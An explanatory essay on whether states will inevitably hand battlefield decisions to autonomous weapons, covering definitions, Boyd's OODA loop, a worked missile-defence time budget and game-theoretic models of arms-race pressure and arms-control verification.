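# How Inevitable Is AI Autonomy Under Competitive Pressure?

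## What does it mean to call AI autonomy inevitable?

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon or a command system to do part of the work of fighting without a person directing it. Mines have given armed forces some autonomy for more than a century, and artificial intelligence is now extending it to tasks that used to need a human eye. Officials, officers and scholars often argue that every state will inevitably hand decisions in war over to machines. War is becoming too fast for people, they say, so a state that keeps people in control of its weapons will lose to one that does not.

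Whether autonomous weapons are inevitable depends a good deal on what "inevitable" means, and people use the word in several senses. They also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. So one expert can call such weapons inevitable while another, describing the same arsenals, says there is still time to stop them.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The US Department of Defense defines it in almost the same words. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats the department's definition as standard because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it.

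A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects the particular object to hit, even if a commander has fixed the area, the hour and the kind of target. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems that makes the same distinction. According to a United Nations transcript, soldiers who send a weapon against a formation they have picked out are selecting the target themselves, but they leave the selection to the weapon if they give it a class of targets to search for. The definition is not yet binding, and a conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

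The definition does not require AI. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, points out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that ordinary software is enough for some of these weapons. Allen's example is the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that attacks radar stations. Machine learning mainly widens the range of targets. The Harpy can find only targets that emit radar signals, but image recognition lets a weapon look for targets that don't.

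Soldiers and scholars describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. In most American drone strikes on individuals, a crew followed someone on video, sometimes for days, and a senior officer gave the order. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Warships' defences against incoming missiles work this way when the crew switches them to automatic. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or stands by to stop it. The usual example is the Harpy, which circles for up to nine hours, waits for a signal that matches its stored library of enemy radars, and homes in on the source. Under the definition, the warship's defences and the Harpy are autonomous weapons, but the piloted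 drone is not.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, although it is often said to. Allen points out that the phrase appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, and quotes an army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons who believed the rule existed. The policy requires most proposals for autonomous weapons to pass a demanding review by senior officials. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the supposed requirement among the "myths" about the subject. American commanders who keep a person in the loop are therefore choosing to do so, and later commanders could choose differently.

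Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how people operate a weapon, and the hardware alone often does not determine which term applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has advertised it as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. Changing the procedure or a few settings would turn the Altius into an autonomous weapon.

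### Autonomy belongs to functions

It is more useful to think of autonomy in weapons as a list of jobs a machine could do than as a type of weapon. A single weapon has to navigate, find possible targets, identify them, choose among them and fire. At a higher level, somebody has to plan the campaign, divide targets among units and, at the extreme, decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A state can automate any one of these jobs and leave the others to people.

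Even specialists are often confused on this point. Allen mentions a Pentagon official who said in 2020 that future hypersonic missiles should use autonomy and AI. The official meant that software would optimise the missile's flight, not choose its target, but a foreign government worried about nuclear-armed missiles might well have misunderstood.

States also allow autonomy for some uses of a function but not others. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive let weapons under human supervision select and attack targets to defend crewed bases and vehicles from attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. These weapons could select targets such as rockets, but not people.

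The upper part of the list gets too little attention. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande (2026) argue for looking at the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and sets the timing of strikes, rather than at the drone. That software selects targets in exactly the Pentagon's sense, so they want the definition to cover it. If they are right, an army could require a person to approve every drone attack and still have moved most of the real choice to software, with the operator only approving or rejecting targets that a program had already picked and ranked.

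The pressure to automate is unlikely to be equal across the list. A gun defending a ship must fire within seconds, while a campaign planner has days to decide. Even if people are too slow for the first job, that is very little reason to think they are too slow for the second, so calling autonomy inevitable there requires a separate argument.

### What the word "inevitable" covers

Claims that AI autonomy is inevitable differ mainly in whether they are conditional. The unconditional claim is that autonomy will be adopted whatever governments decide, while the conditional claim is that it will be adopted unless rivals can limit it together. The conditional claim rests on competitive pressure, which is the loss a state expects if it holds back while a rival adopts a technology.

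A well-known example of the conditional version is a 2015 open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology and robotics experts, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. NDTV's *New report calls for ban on killer robots amid UN meeting* quotes the letter's warning that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Because this outcome depends on a power pushing ahead, people who believe the conditional version have reason to negotiate, whereas belief in the unconditional version is a reason to build quickly and well. The two versions become equivalent only if joint limits turn out to be impossible.

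Claims of both kinds also vary in scope and timing. Some concern a few functions, such as missile defence, while others concern every function up to nuclear launch. Some say autonomy is coming within years, and others only that it will come eventually. It also matters whether a claim predicts that states will develop autonomous weapons (have them working), deploy them (give them to units) or use them (let them attack in war without approval). A weapon can be deployed without being used this way. The Altius is able to act alone and has reached the field, but its operators do not let it act alone.

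The weakest version of the inevitability claim is that some states will eventually develop autonomy for some functions, which happened decades ago. The strongest is that all major powers will soon use autonomy for every function, whatever anybody decides. Much of the writing on the subject supports the weak version with evidence and then draws conclusions that need the strong one.

### Hammes, Goose and the weapons that already exist

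In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023), T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues that fully autonomous weapons are "not only inevitable" but have been in the US arsenal since at least 1979. That year the United States fielded the Captor mine, a torpedo anchored to the seabed that launched once its sensors confirmed a designated target in range. Today, American Quickstrike sea mines select their own targets, and more than ten countries operate the Harpy. Landmines have killed people for well over a century without anyone deciding to kill at that moment.

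Hammes thinks people still have a role, because somebody designs the trigger, chooses the place and arms the weapon. In an earlier version of the argument on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Hammes proposes calling this "human starts the loop". That essay concludes that the time for arguing about whether weapons should be autonomous has passed, and that widespread use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield is inevitable.

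Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch had argued the opposite in *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (2014). Goose wrote that such weapons "do not yet exist" and that a treaty could keep them from ever existing. Yet Goose defined them in nearly the same words as the Pentagon, as weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The Captor and the Harpy fit that description, but Goose mentions neither. The essay is about robots that would have to tell a soldier from a civilian or recognise that a wounded man is surrendering. Hammes begins with a torpedo on a cable, whereas Rebecca Gordon's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems and the fight to contain them*, which also rejects inevitability, begins with a million drones, each the size of a deck of cards, looking for people to kill by traits such as skin colour.

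Definitions of autonomy can make this worse, sometimes intentionally. Lundgren and Wood describe how the British defence ministry once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could meet that standard, so Britain could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood advise that a definition should not settle in advance whether autonomous weapons exist. A definition broad enough to include landmines makes the opposite error. It makes autonomy look like an accomplished fact, so the question of whether machines should hunt people in a town can seem already settled.

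The dispute over whether autonomous weapons exist has since faded. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* now states that some "have existed for years", though only in limited types, places and conditions. Hammes likewise writes in The Cove that autonomy has so far been used only for specific operational problems. The reason for these limits is still disputed. Hammes attributes the narrow use to technical limitations, which AI is removing. If that is the full explanation, the limits will disappear as the technology improves. But governments may also have kept autonomy to seabeds and radar stations because they did not want it elsewhere, in which case the narrow use of Captor and its successors over forty years was partly a choice. The mines by themselves are consistent with either explanation.

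Goose and Hammes are also closer on competition than they seem. Goose warned that if even one nation acquired these weapons, others might feel they had to follow, and that without a ban soon "it will be too late". His view is at least very close to conditional inevitability. Hammes denies that the condition for avoiding this outcome can be met, arguing that past treaties only briefly slowed effective and affordable weapons.

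### Restraint and its three forms

According to The Cove, Hammes's general rule is that states adopt weapons that are practical, affordable and in their interest, "with some exceptions in the area of weapons of mass destruction". These exceptions deserve more attention. They are cases of restraint, which means declining, delaying or reversing the development, deployment or use of a weapon that is thought useful.

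A state declines a weapon when it could pursue it but does not. For example, the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb were never carried out. A state delays when it goes ahead later than it could have, as India did with nuclear weapons amid political and bureaucratic infighting. It reverses when it gives up something it already has or has begun, as happened with the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. These examples come from *Paths Untaken* (2022) by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who has elsewhere counted about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment across technologies. Maas attributes some cases to moral concern and treaty commitments, and others to cost, rivalry between institutions or doubt that the technology would work.

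Maas also explains why such cases are easy to miss. A weapon that nobody built leaves little trace, and people who do come across it tend to assume that it could never have worked. That assumption protects Hammes's rule from any counterexample, because people can later call whatever a state gave up impractical or against its interest. Avoiding this problem means judging usefulness by what people thought before the decision: whether officers asked for the weapon, whether the government had spent money on it, and whether a rival was building one.

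### What would count against each version

| Version of the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | A government able to build a useful weapon, with a rival to worry about, decides against it and keeps to the decision |
| Conditional | A state holds back alone while a rival goes ahead, and neither suffers a serious loss nor changes its mind |
| All functions | Competing states keep one function in human hands for decades although machines could perform it |
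| Soon | The predicted date passes and people still make the decision |
| Eventually | No single case; only a long trend of limits that last and of pressure that weakens |
| Developed, deployed or used | States leave a workable design unbuilt, keep a finished weapon out of service, or field it and still require approval for each attack |

If rivals agree to limit AI autonomy and the agreement holds, that counts against the claim that autonomy is inevitable. It is consistent with the narrower claim that autonomy is inevitable unless rivals can limit it together, and it shows that they sometimes can. Evidence for inevitability would be a case where a state tried to hold back but gave in because its rival did not hold back.

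The history of past weapons can disprove a general rule about competition, but it doesn't show that AI will follow the exceptions. Autonomy is cheaper to copy than a nuclear arsenal and harder to detect, and a drone that now waits for approval may need only new software to act without it. The historical cases should therefore be considered alongside direct evidence about automation, especially from situations where machines could already do the job faster and commanders had to decide whether to let them.

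The claim that AI autonomy will come eventually is the hardest version to test, because its defenders can always say that more time is needed. It is also the least useful version to a government, which has to decide what to build and what to negotiate over the next ten or twenty years. A limit on autonomy that lasted thirty years and then failed would be consistent with the claim, even though it would have changed how a generation of wars was fought.

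## Why would the speed of war push humans out of the decision?

People who expect limits on autonomy to fail usually give speed as the reason. Software can react in milliseconds, a person needs seconds at best, and the slower side in a fight may not get a second chance. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The side with the faster decision cycle wins.
2. The human is the slowest part of the cycle.
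3. Rivals will remove the human to gain speed.
4. Every state that does not want to lose must therefore do the same.

Most people who argue this way have particular decisions in mind, and the argument is much better for some decisions than for others.

### Boyd's loop

The modern idea that the side with the faster decision cycle wins comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who died in 1997. Boyd described fighting as a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, now called the OODA loop. A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is and what it is about to do, picks a manoeuvre and flies it. By then the other aircraft has moved, and the cycle starts again. A pilot who completes the loop faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists. Soldiers call this getting inside the enemy's loop. Grant Hammond recounts in the introduction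 to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) that Boyd had a standing $40 bet that he could get behind any other pilot within 40 seconds, and never lost it.

Boyd later applied the loop to whole armies. A writer for INFORMS (2010), a society for operations research, complains that people reduce Boyd's idea to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". In the thesis *Shaping and Adapting*, Tremblay, a US Marine officer, likewise objects that the armed forces have come to value absolute speed, when Boyd cared about being faster and more effective than a particular enemy.

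Boyd's own slides support the critics. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987), he called orientation the most important part of the loop because people's experience and picture of the world shape what they notice and choose. He warned that rapid action without harmony among the people involved ends in chaos. He also scorned the military's habit of responding to each failure of command with more sensors, computers and satellites. He proposed relying instead on trust between commanders and subordinates who had shared enough experience to act without long instructions.

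So Boyd's theory is weak support for removing humans just because they are the slowest part of the process. A machine that understood a situation both better and sooner than a person would still fit the theory, but one that was only faster might not.

### From "Terminators" to 90 seconds

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines only helped people, and the Terminators turned out to be "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, quotes the question in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He calls the situation a classic security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind.

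At the time, Work said the United States would not give machines authority to kill. In remarks reported in the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he said it would delegate only in areas that move faster than humans can react, "like cyber or electronic warfare". By 2019 he sounded less sure that the exception would stay small. In an interview excerpted in HotAir's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019), he asked at what point the human becomes "an impediment" and said there was no way a person could keep up at machine speed. The article discussed missiles flying a mile a second and self-directed swarms of drones, which go well beyond his earlier examples of cyber and electronic warfare.

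Some Chinese military writers expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human minds can no longer keep pace with combat. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) surveyed writings from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and found that these writers would move commanders from in the loop to on the loop. Commanders would plan and keep ultimate authority without taking part in each combat decision. Kania found no settled PLA theory on the subject, and some Chinese writers cautioned that AI is not "all powerful".

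Much of the PLA's excitement came from a 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Chinese officers held high-level seminars about the match. But Go players take turns, so a player who thinks faster gets no extra moves. AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, so its win is some evidence that machines can make good decisions, but very little evidence that speed is valuable.

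The American counterpart of the singularity is "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain gave the word its current meaning in a 2017 article. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) identifies Husain as the chief executive of an AI company. According to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, Allen and Husain defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from Boyd's loop, making responses nearly instantaneous. Elsewhere they describe people giving "broad, high-level inputs" while machines plan, carry out and adapt the mission, making thousands of individual decisions. This is the most sweeping version of the speed argument, because it covers planning as well as firing.

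On a podcast in 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael said a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. He also argued that an autonomous response would be low risk "because it's in space" and the target is a weapon already on its way. This second argument would hold at any speed, because space has no bystanders to hit by mistake, but it would rarely apply in a town.

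### A time budget for one ship

Michael's 90 seconds was hypothetical, but the time available in a case like this can be worked out. A warship under attack from a missile that skims the sea is a simple example. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close. If the radar is h₁ metres up and the missile flies at h₂ metres, the radar can first see it at a distance in kilometres of about

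4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where the 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. With a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, this comes to 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile travelling at 1 km per second, roughly three times the speed of sound, covers that distance in 28 seconds. One travelling at 0.3 km per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 92 seconds.

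The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm that it is tracking a real missile, and the ship's interceptor flies at 1 km per second and has to hit the attacker at least 5 km from the ship. The crew then loses the 5 seconds of tracking, the 5 seconds the interceptor needs to reach the attacker, and the time the attacker would take to fly the last 5 km.

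| | Missile at 1 km/s | Missile at 0.3 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to impact | 28 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Time left for the decision | about 13 seconds | about 65 seconds |
| Missiles one person can consider, at 5 seconds each | 2 | 13 |

A trained person has time to look, think and fire when one slow missile approaches. If 20 missiles arrive together, one person spending 5 seconds on each needs 100 seconds, which is longer than even the slow missiles take to arrive. Five operators sharing the work would need 20 seconds, which is quick enough for the slow missiles but not the fast ones. Many missiles can therefore overwhelm a human crew that could stop a single missile at the same speed.

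The crew can also switch the system to automatic. They then make only one decision, no matter how many missiles come, but the ship's defences become an autonomous weapon.

The crew's difficulty comes as much from the low radar as from the fast missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 km. From that distance, the fast missile takes almost 4 minutes to arrive and the slow one takes 13. A navy can therefore extend the warning time, which the speed argument treats as fixed. To do so, it would have to keep an aircraft in the air and buy interceptors that can hit targets beyond the ship's own horizon, and both are expensive.

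Automation can also give people more time to decide. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre pointed out that leaders who receive a warning of nuclear attack have only minutes to respond. If automated detection gave them an earlier and more reliable warning, they would have longer to think, which would make it easier to leave the decision with people.

### Engagements and operations

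In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre distinguishes the speed of engagement from the pace of operations. The speed of engagement is how quickly events unfold between detecting a target and the last useful moment to fire. The pace of operations is how quickly a whole force finds targets, plans, moves, resupplies and fights again over days and weeks. He writes that engagements already require automation in a few places, such as the immediate defence of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles. Extending machine control to broader areas of war would be a significant change.

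Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity are claims about the pace of operations, but people mostly illustrate them with engagements. Decisions outside engagements tend to allow much more time. An analyst who locates an enemy commander may have an hour before the commander moves on, or several days. Staffs plan campaigns over weeks. Governments often argue for months before starting a war, and few, if any, seem to have lost because their cabinet deliberated a few hours longer than the enemy's.

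Removing human approval from a strike saves a larger share of the total time when the other steps are faster. Suppose intelligence officers take six hours to find a target, a commander takes two minutes to approve the strike, and a drone takes 20 minutes to get there. Removing the commander shortens the process by about half of one per cent. If software then cuts the search to ten minutes, the commander's two minutes become 6 per cent of the total. And if the software finds 200 targets an hour, a commander who can approve only 30 an hour becomes the bottleneck, despite working as fast as before.

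This is the best case for calling the human the slowest part of the cycle. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) see a similar problem in campaigns to influence what people believe. They argue that by the time officers have worked through their information and acted, the situation they studied has changed. They want machines to do the observing, most of the orienting and the acting, faster than any person could, while people set the limits and still make the decision.

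The commander may not be the only bottleneck, though. An army that approves 200 strikes an hour also needs 200 munitions an hour and the vehicles and aircraft to deliver them, and few armies could keep that up for long. Speed also has political limits. In 2003, American-led forces with advanced sensors and networked command quickly defeated Iraq's regular army but then faced an insurgency, and faster targeting would not have settled who was to govern the country. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) treats the insurgency as showing a limit on what military technology could do to achieve political goals.

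Scharre thinks the two kinds of speed could eventually merge. He told 80,000 Hours that in several decades both sides might have swarms of thousands of drones along an entire front, reacting to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. People would be like a coach on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not the play. Armies would then face the same problem as the ship. This is a forecast, and in the same interview he said that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely and that the drones were not really cooperating with each other.

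### When a fast bad decision wins

The 1991 Gulf War is probably the most popular example of a faster decision cycle winning. Hammond writes that Boyd was pleased to hear commanders credit the victory to getting inside the enemy's decision cycle. But the coalition did so with people making the decisions. It needed to be faster than Iraq, and better training, communications and intelligence were enough for that.

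Work worried that an opponent that had handed its decisions to machines would be harder to outpace. Whether bad but fast decisions beat good but slow ones depends on how often the slow ones come too late. Suppose a machine is right 80 per cent of the time, a person is right 95 per cent of the time, and a late decision is as harmful as a wrong one. The machine then does better if the person decides in time in fewer than 84 per cent of cases (0.80 divided by 0.95). A crew facing fast missiles could easily fall below that threshold, while an officer choosing a target from a week of surveillance would almost never do so.

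This sum treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and in war they are not. A ship that fires at a flock of birds wastes an interceptor, but American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, and a mistaken retaliation in a crisis could start a war. The more harm a wrong shot does compared with a late one, the more accurate a machine has to be before its speed is worth having. Discussing the Cuban Missile Crisis, Scharre argued that a government can tell an officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and the officer will have some idea of what that means. He was less confident that an AI system would.

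Speed has also been overrated in weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* points to Russia's hypersonic missiles, the only ones any state had used in combat when the article appeared. Ukrainian forces intercepted many of them, and the rest did not do significantly more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. Supporters of automation could fairly reply that Ukraine needed quick defences to shoot them down, but the attacker's speed still did not decide the war.

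The article also describes a "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because the enemy won't find an answer. In the early 1970s the United States began deploying nuclear missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads, expecting to keep its lead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same, with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Similarly, a state that gains a few seconds by removing its human operators may keep that advantage only until its rival removes them too.

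### What rivals want, and whether others must follow

The evidence that rivals will take people out of the loop to gain speed is weaker than confident predictions suggest. Kania thought the PLA could prove less reluctant than the United States to do so, but the Chinese authors she read kept commanders in overall charge. Work predicted in 2016 that authoritarian governments might like autonomous weapons because they would concentrate the power to act in the hands of a few leaders, not because of speed.

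The two countries' writers also borrow from each other. Kania found that PLA authors knew Boyd's loop well, followed American defence plans closely and took most of their terms for human-machine teamwork from American writings. American authors in turn cite the Chinese singularity, as Scharre did in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Each side may therefore be mistaking some of its own speculation, repeated by the other, for the other's intentions. The resulting fear could still do harm, since governments can act on it anyway.

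Even a state whose rival automates has alternatives to automating its own forces. It can spread them out, hide them, use decoys or protect them better, so that the enemy gains less by shooting first. These measures won't always be enough, and a ship with 13 seconds to react will probably need an automatic defence as well.

### Autonomy for other reasons

Armed forces have reasons besides reaction time to want autonomy. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, its operator can no longer direct it, so the drone must either abandon the attack or finish it alone. This is true even if it is flying slowly towards a parked truck. Operators may also be scarce. If every drone needs its own operator, an army with 10,000 drones and 1,000 operators can fly only 1,000 drones at once. Operators also cost money to train and pay, which matters more as drones get cheaper.

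Coordination is another motive for removing humans. Scharre compares a large swarm to a game of football with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. No human captain could direct it, even if the players only walked. Some people also expect machines to make better decisions. A contributor to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that military research should start from the assumption that human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI. If that is right, an army would have grounds to remove the human even when it had plenty of time to decide.

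These motives call for different remedies. Jam-resistant radios help keep the link to a drone from being cut, and training more pilots eases the pilot shortage, but neither gives a ship's crew more time to react. A limit on autonomy designed around reaction time could therefore leave most of the pressure to automate cheap drones unaddressed.

Officials sometimes also use "speed" to mean how quickly the armed forces adopt AI. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, used it this way when he said that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins", according to Lawfare. Fast adoption doesn't necessarily push humans out of decisions about using force, since an army could use the AI to schedule aircraft repairs.

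### Approval without judgement

A person can keep the formal power to approve an attack but have too little time to judge it. Anisha Mohammed, an Oxford undergraduate, argues in the Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* that this is a more immediate danger than machines making the decision without a person. She writes that AI systems that sort intelligence and recommend targets leave commanders formally in charge, but shorten the time for thought and make disagreement look reckless. She points to reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used software to generate large numbers of potential targets for people to approve. Her essay contains no measurements of how officers actually decide.

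The arithmetic, at least, supports her claim. An officer who reviews 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each. With 1,000 targets, the officer has 29 seconds for each. That is about as long as the fast missile takes to reach the ship, but here there may be no incoming weapon. The deadline comes from the length of the list, so the officer's superiors could allow more time for each target by adding reviewers or asking for fewer targets.

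If Boyd was right that orientation shapes every decision, then a person who decides after a machine has done most of the orienting is relying on the machine's interpretation of the situation. Murray and colleagues leave the decision to people so that someone remains accountable for the use of force. That arrangement can preserve accountability and still leave the person with little basis for saying no.

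As a remedy, Mohammed proposes deliberately slowing decisions through compulsory human review before a conflict escalates, fixed delays for the riskiest decisions, and separate teams to challenge the software's recommendations. These measures take time, so a commander who believes that the side with the faster decision cycle always wins will want to cut them. Delay does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but when the target may drive away within the hour, a commander has to weigh the chance of losing it against the chance of hitting the wrong people.

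## Can rivals be driven into automation that none of them wants?

The last step in the argument from speed is that every state must automate once a rival does. If so, governments could end up letting machines make decisions that every government would rather leave to people. This could happen even if none of them were reckless or aggressive, as long as each feared being the only one to hold back.

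### The security dilemma

The best-known analysis of this fear is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. A family can put bars on its windows without threatening its neighbors, but states have few defenses that harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that it could only be meant for use against Britain. Jervis agrees that the fleet was aimed at Britain, but he thinks the British often overlooked the threat their own ships already posed.

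There is no world government to settle such a quarrel by guaranteeing both sides' safety. Leaders also make it worse when they assume that everyone knows their intentions are peaceful, because they may then take a rival's alarm as proof of its guilt. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that any nation which saw the NATO treaty as directed against it should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

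Competition between rivals can produce a weapon that helps none of them. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany pursued partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

### Two states and one choice

Game theory can show when rivals are driven into automation that none of them wants. In one example, two states must each decide whether to keep human control of a class of weapons or automate it, without knowing what the other will choose. If both keep human control, each gets 2. If only one automates, it gains an advantage worth 3 and the other gets 0. If both automate, each gets 1, because their gains in speed cancel out and both have less control over their own forces.

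| | B keeps human control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human control | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A automates | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps human control, A gets 3 by automating and 2 by keeping human control too. If B automates, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by keeping human control. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both automate and get 1, although both would have got 2 if they had kept human control. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to automate would not help by itself, because it changes none of the payoffs.

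Officials have reasoned in this way for a long time. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built one, be much worse off if only Russia did, and waste a good deal of money if both did. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis points out that it left out the possibility that neither side would build.

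### When automating alone is a bad idea

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a state can expect to gain from automating when its rival holds back, which may not be true. An automated force can fire by mistake, and the rival may shoot back even if people control its weapons. If both sides have automated, a mistake could start a flash war, in which their systems react to each other and escalate before people can step in. For example, one side's air defences might mistake a stray drone for an attack and shoot it down. The other side's software might then detect the launch and strike the launcher, and the first side's software could classify that strike as the start of a larger attack while officers are still reading the first alert.

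Suppose the risk of accidents lowers the payoff for automating alone from 3 to 1.5, and the other payoffs stay the same. Mutual control is now the best outcome for both states. But if B automates, A will still automate too, because it gets 1 by automating and 0 by holding back. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both automate. This game is called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which a group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

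Whether a state should hold back depends on how far it trusts its rival. Let p be the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back then pays 2p on average, and automating pays 1.5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 0.5p. Holding back is at least as good if

2p ≥ 1 + 0.5p, which means p ≥ 2/3

A state that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back should therefore automate, even though it would not want to automate alone. Its rival may be making the same calculation. This is the clearest case of automation that nobody wants, because in the prisoner's dilemma each state would like to be the only one to automate.

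Robert Work's question about competitors that "go to Terminators" is not enough to tell which game the rivals are playing, because it concerns a rival that has already automated. In both games, the best reply to such a rival is to automate too. The games differ only in what a state should do if its rival holds back.

Other changes to the payoffs matter as much as accidents. If a state could hold back alone and still get 0.5 instead of 0, it would need to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back too. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, so making states less vulnerable helps them cooperate. Around 1960 some American analysts even argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better against attack.

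If mutual automation became the worst outcome, while automating alone was still worth 3, the states would be playing the game of Chicken. Each would want to convince the other that it would automate no matter what, so that the other would back down. A government might even advertise a system it could not switch off. Danger alone therefore does not guarantee that states will be cautious.

States may also value the same outcomes differently. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an example in which both players automate, even though only one of them would prefer to do so regardless of the other's choice. Suppose A values automating alone at 1.5 and B values it at 3. If they play only once, B automates whatever A does, and A, expecting this, automates as well.

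### Playing again, and catching cheats

Rivals usually deal with each other for decades, which gives them a chance to punish cheating. Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoff for automating alone returned to 3. Each agrees not to automate as long as the other doesn't. A state that discovers cheating automates permanently.

Whether this agreement can last depends on two numbers. The discount factor, d, measures how much a state cares about the future. If d is 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. The other number, k, is how many rounds a state can cheat before its rival detects it and responds.

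A state that keeps the agreement gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets 3 for k rounds and then 1 in every round after that, which is worth (3 − 2dᵏ)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

dᵏ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in each round before its rival reacts, and the bottom is how far its payoff drops afterwards. For the agreement to hold, d must be at least 0.5 if cheating is detected after one round, 0.84 if detection takes four rounds, and 0.93 if it takes ten. If a round is a year, a government that values each year at 80 per cent of the one before (d = 0.8) would keep an agreement if its rival could catch it cheating within three years, but not if that took four.

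Quick detection can therefore make up for a lack of patience. A government that expects war soon, or expects to lose office, may put little value on the future, and it will keep an agreement only if cheating would be detected quickly. But the speed of detection matters less when there is little to gain from cheating. If the payoff from automating alone were 2.2 instead of 3, an agreement could survive a four-round delay in detection with a d of only 0.64.

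In practice, detection depends on chance as well as time. Dasdan proved a version of the condition in which the rival has a fixed chance of noticing in each round. With the payoffs used here and a one-in-four chance, d must be at least 0.8. His result assumes that there are no false alarms. That is a demanding assumption, because a strike that an officer approved in two seconds may look exactly like one that nobody approved. The agreement may not last long if a single mistake ends it for good. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, also includes the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions for cooperation.

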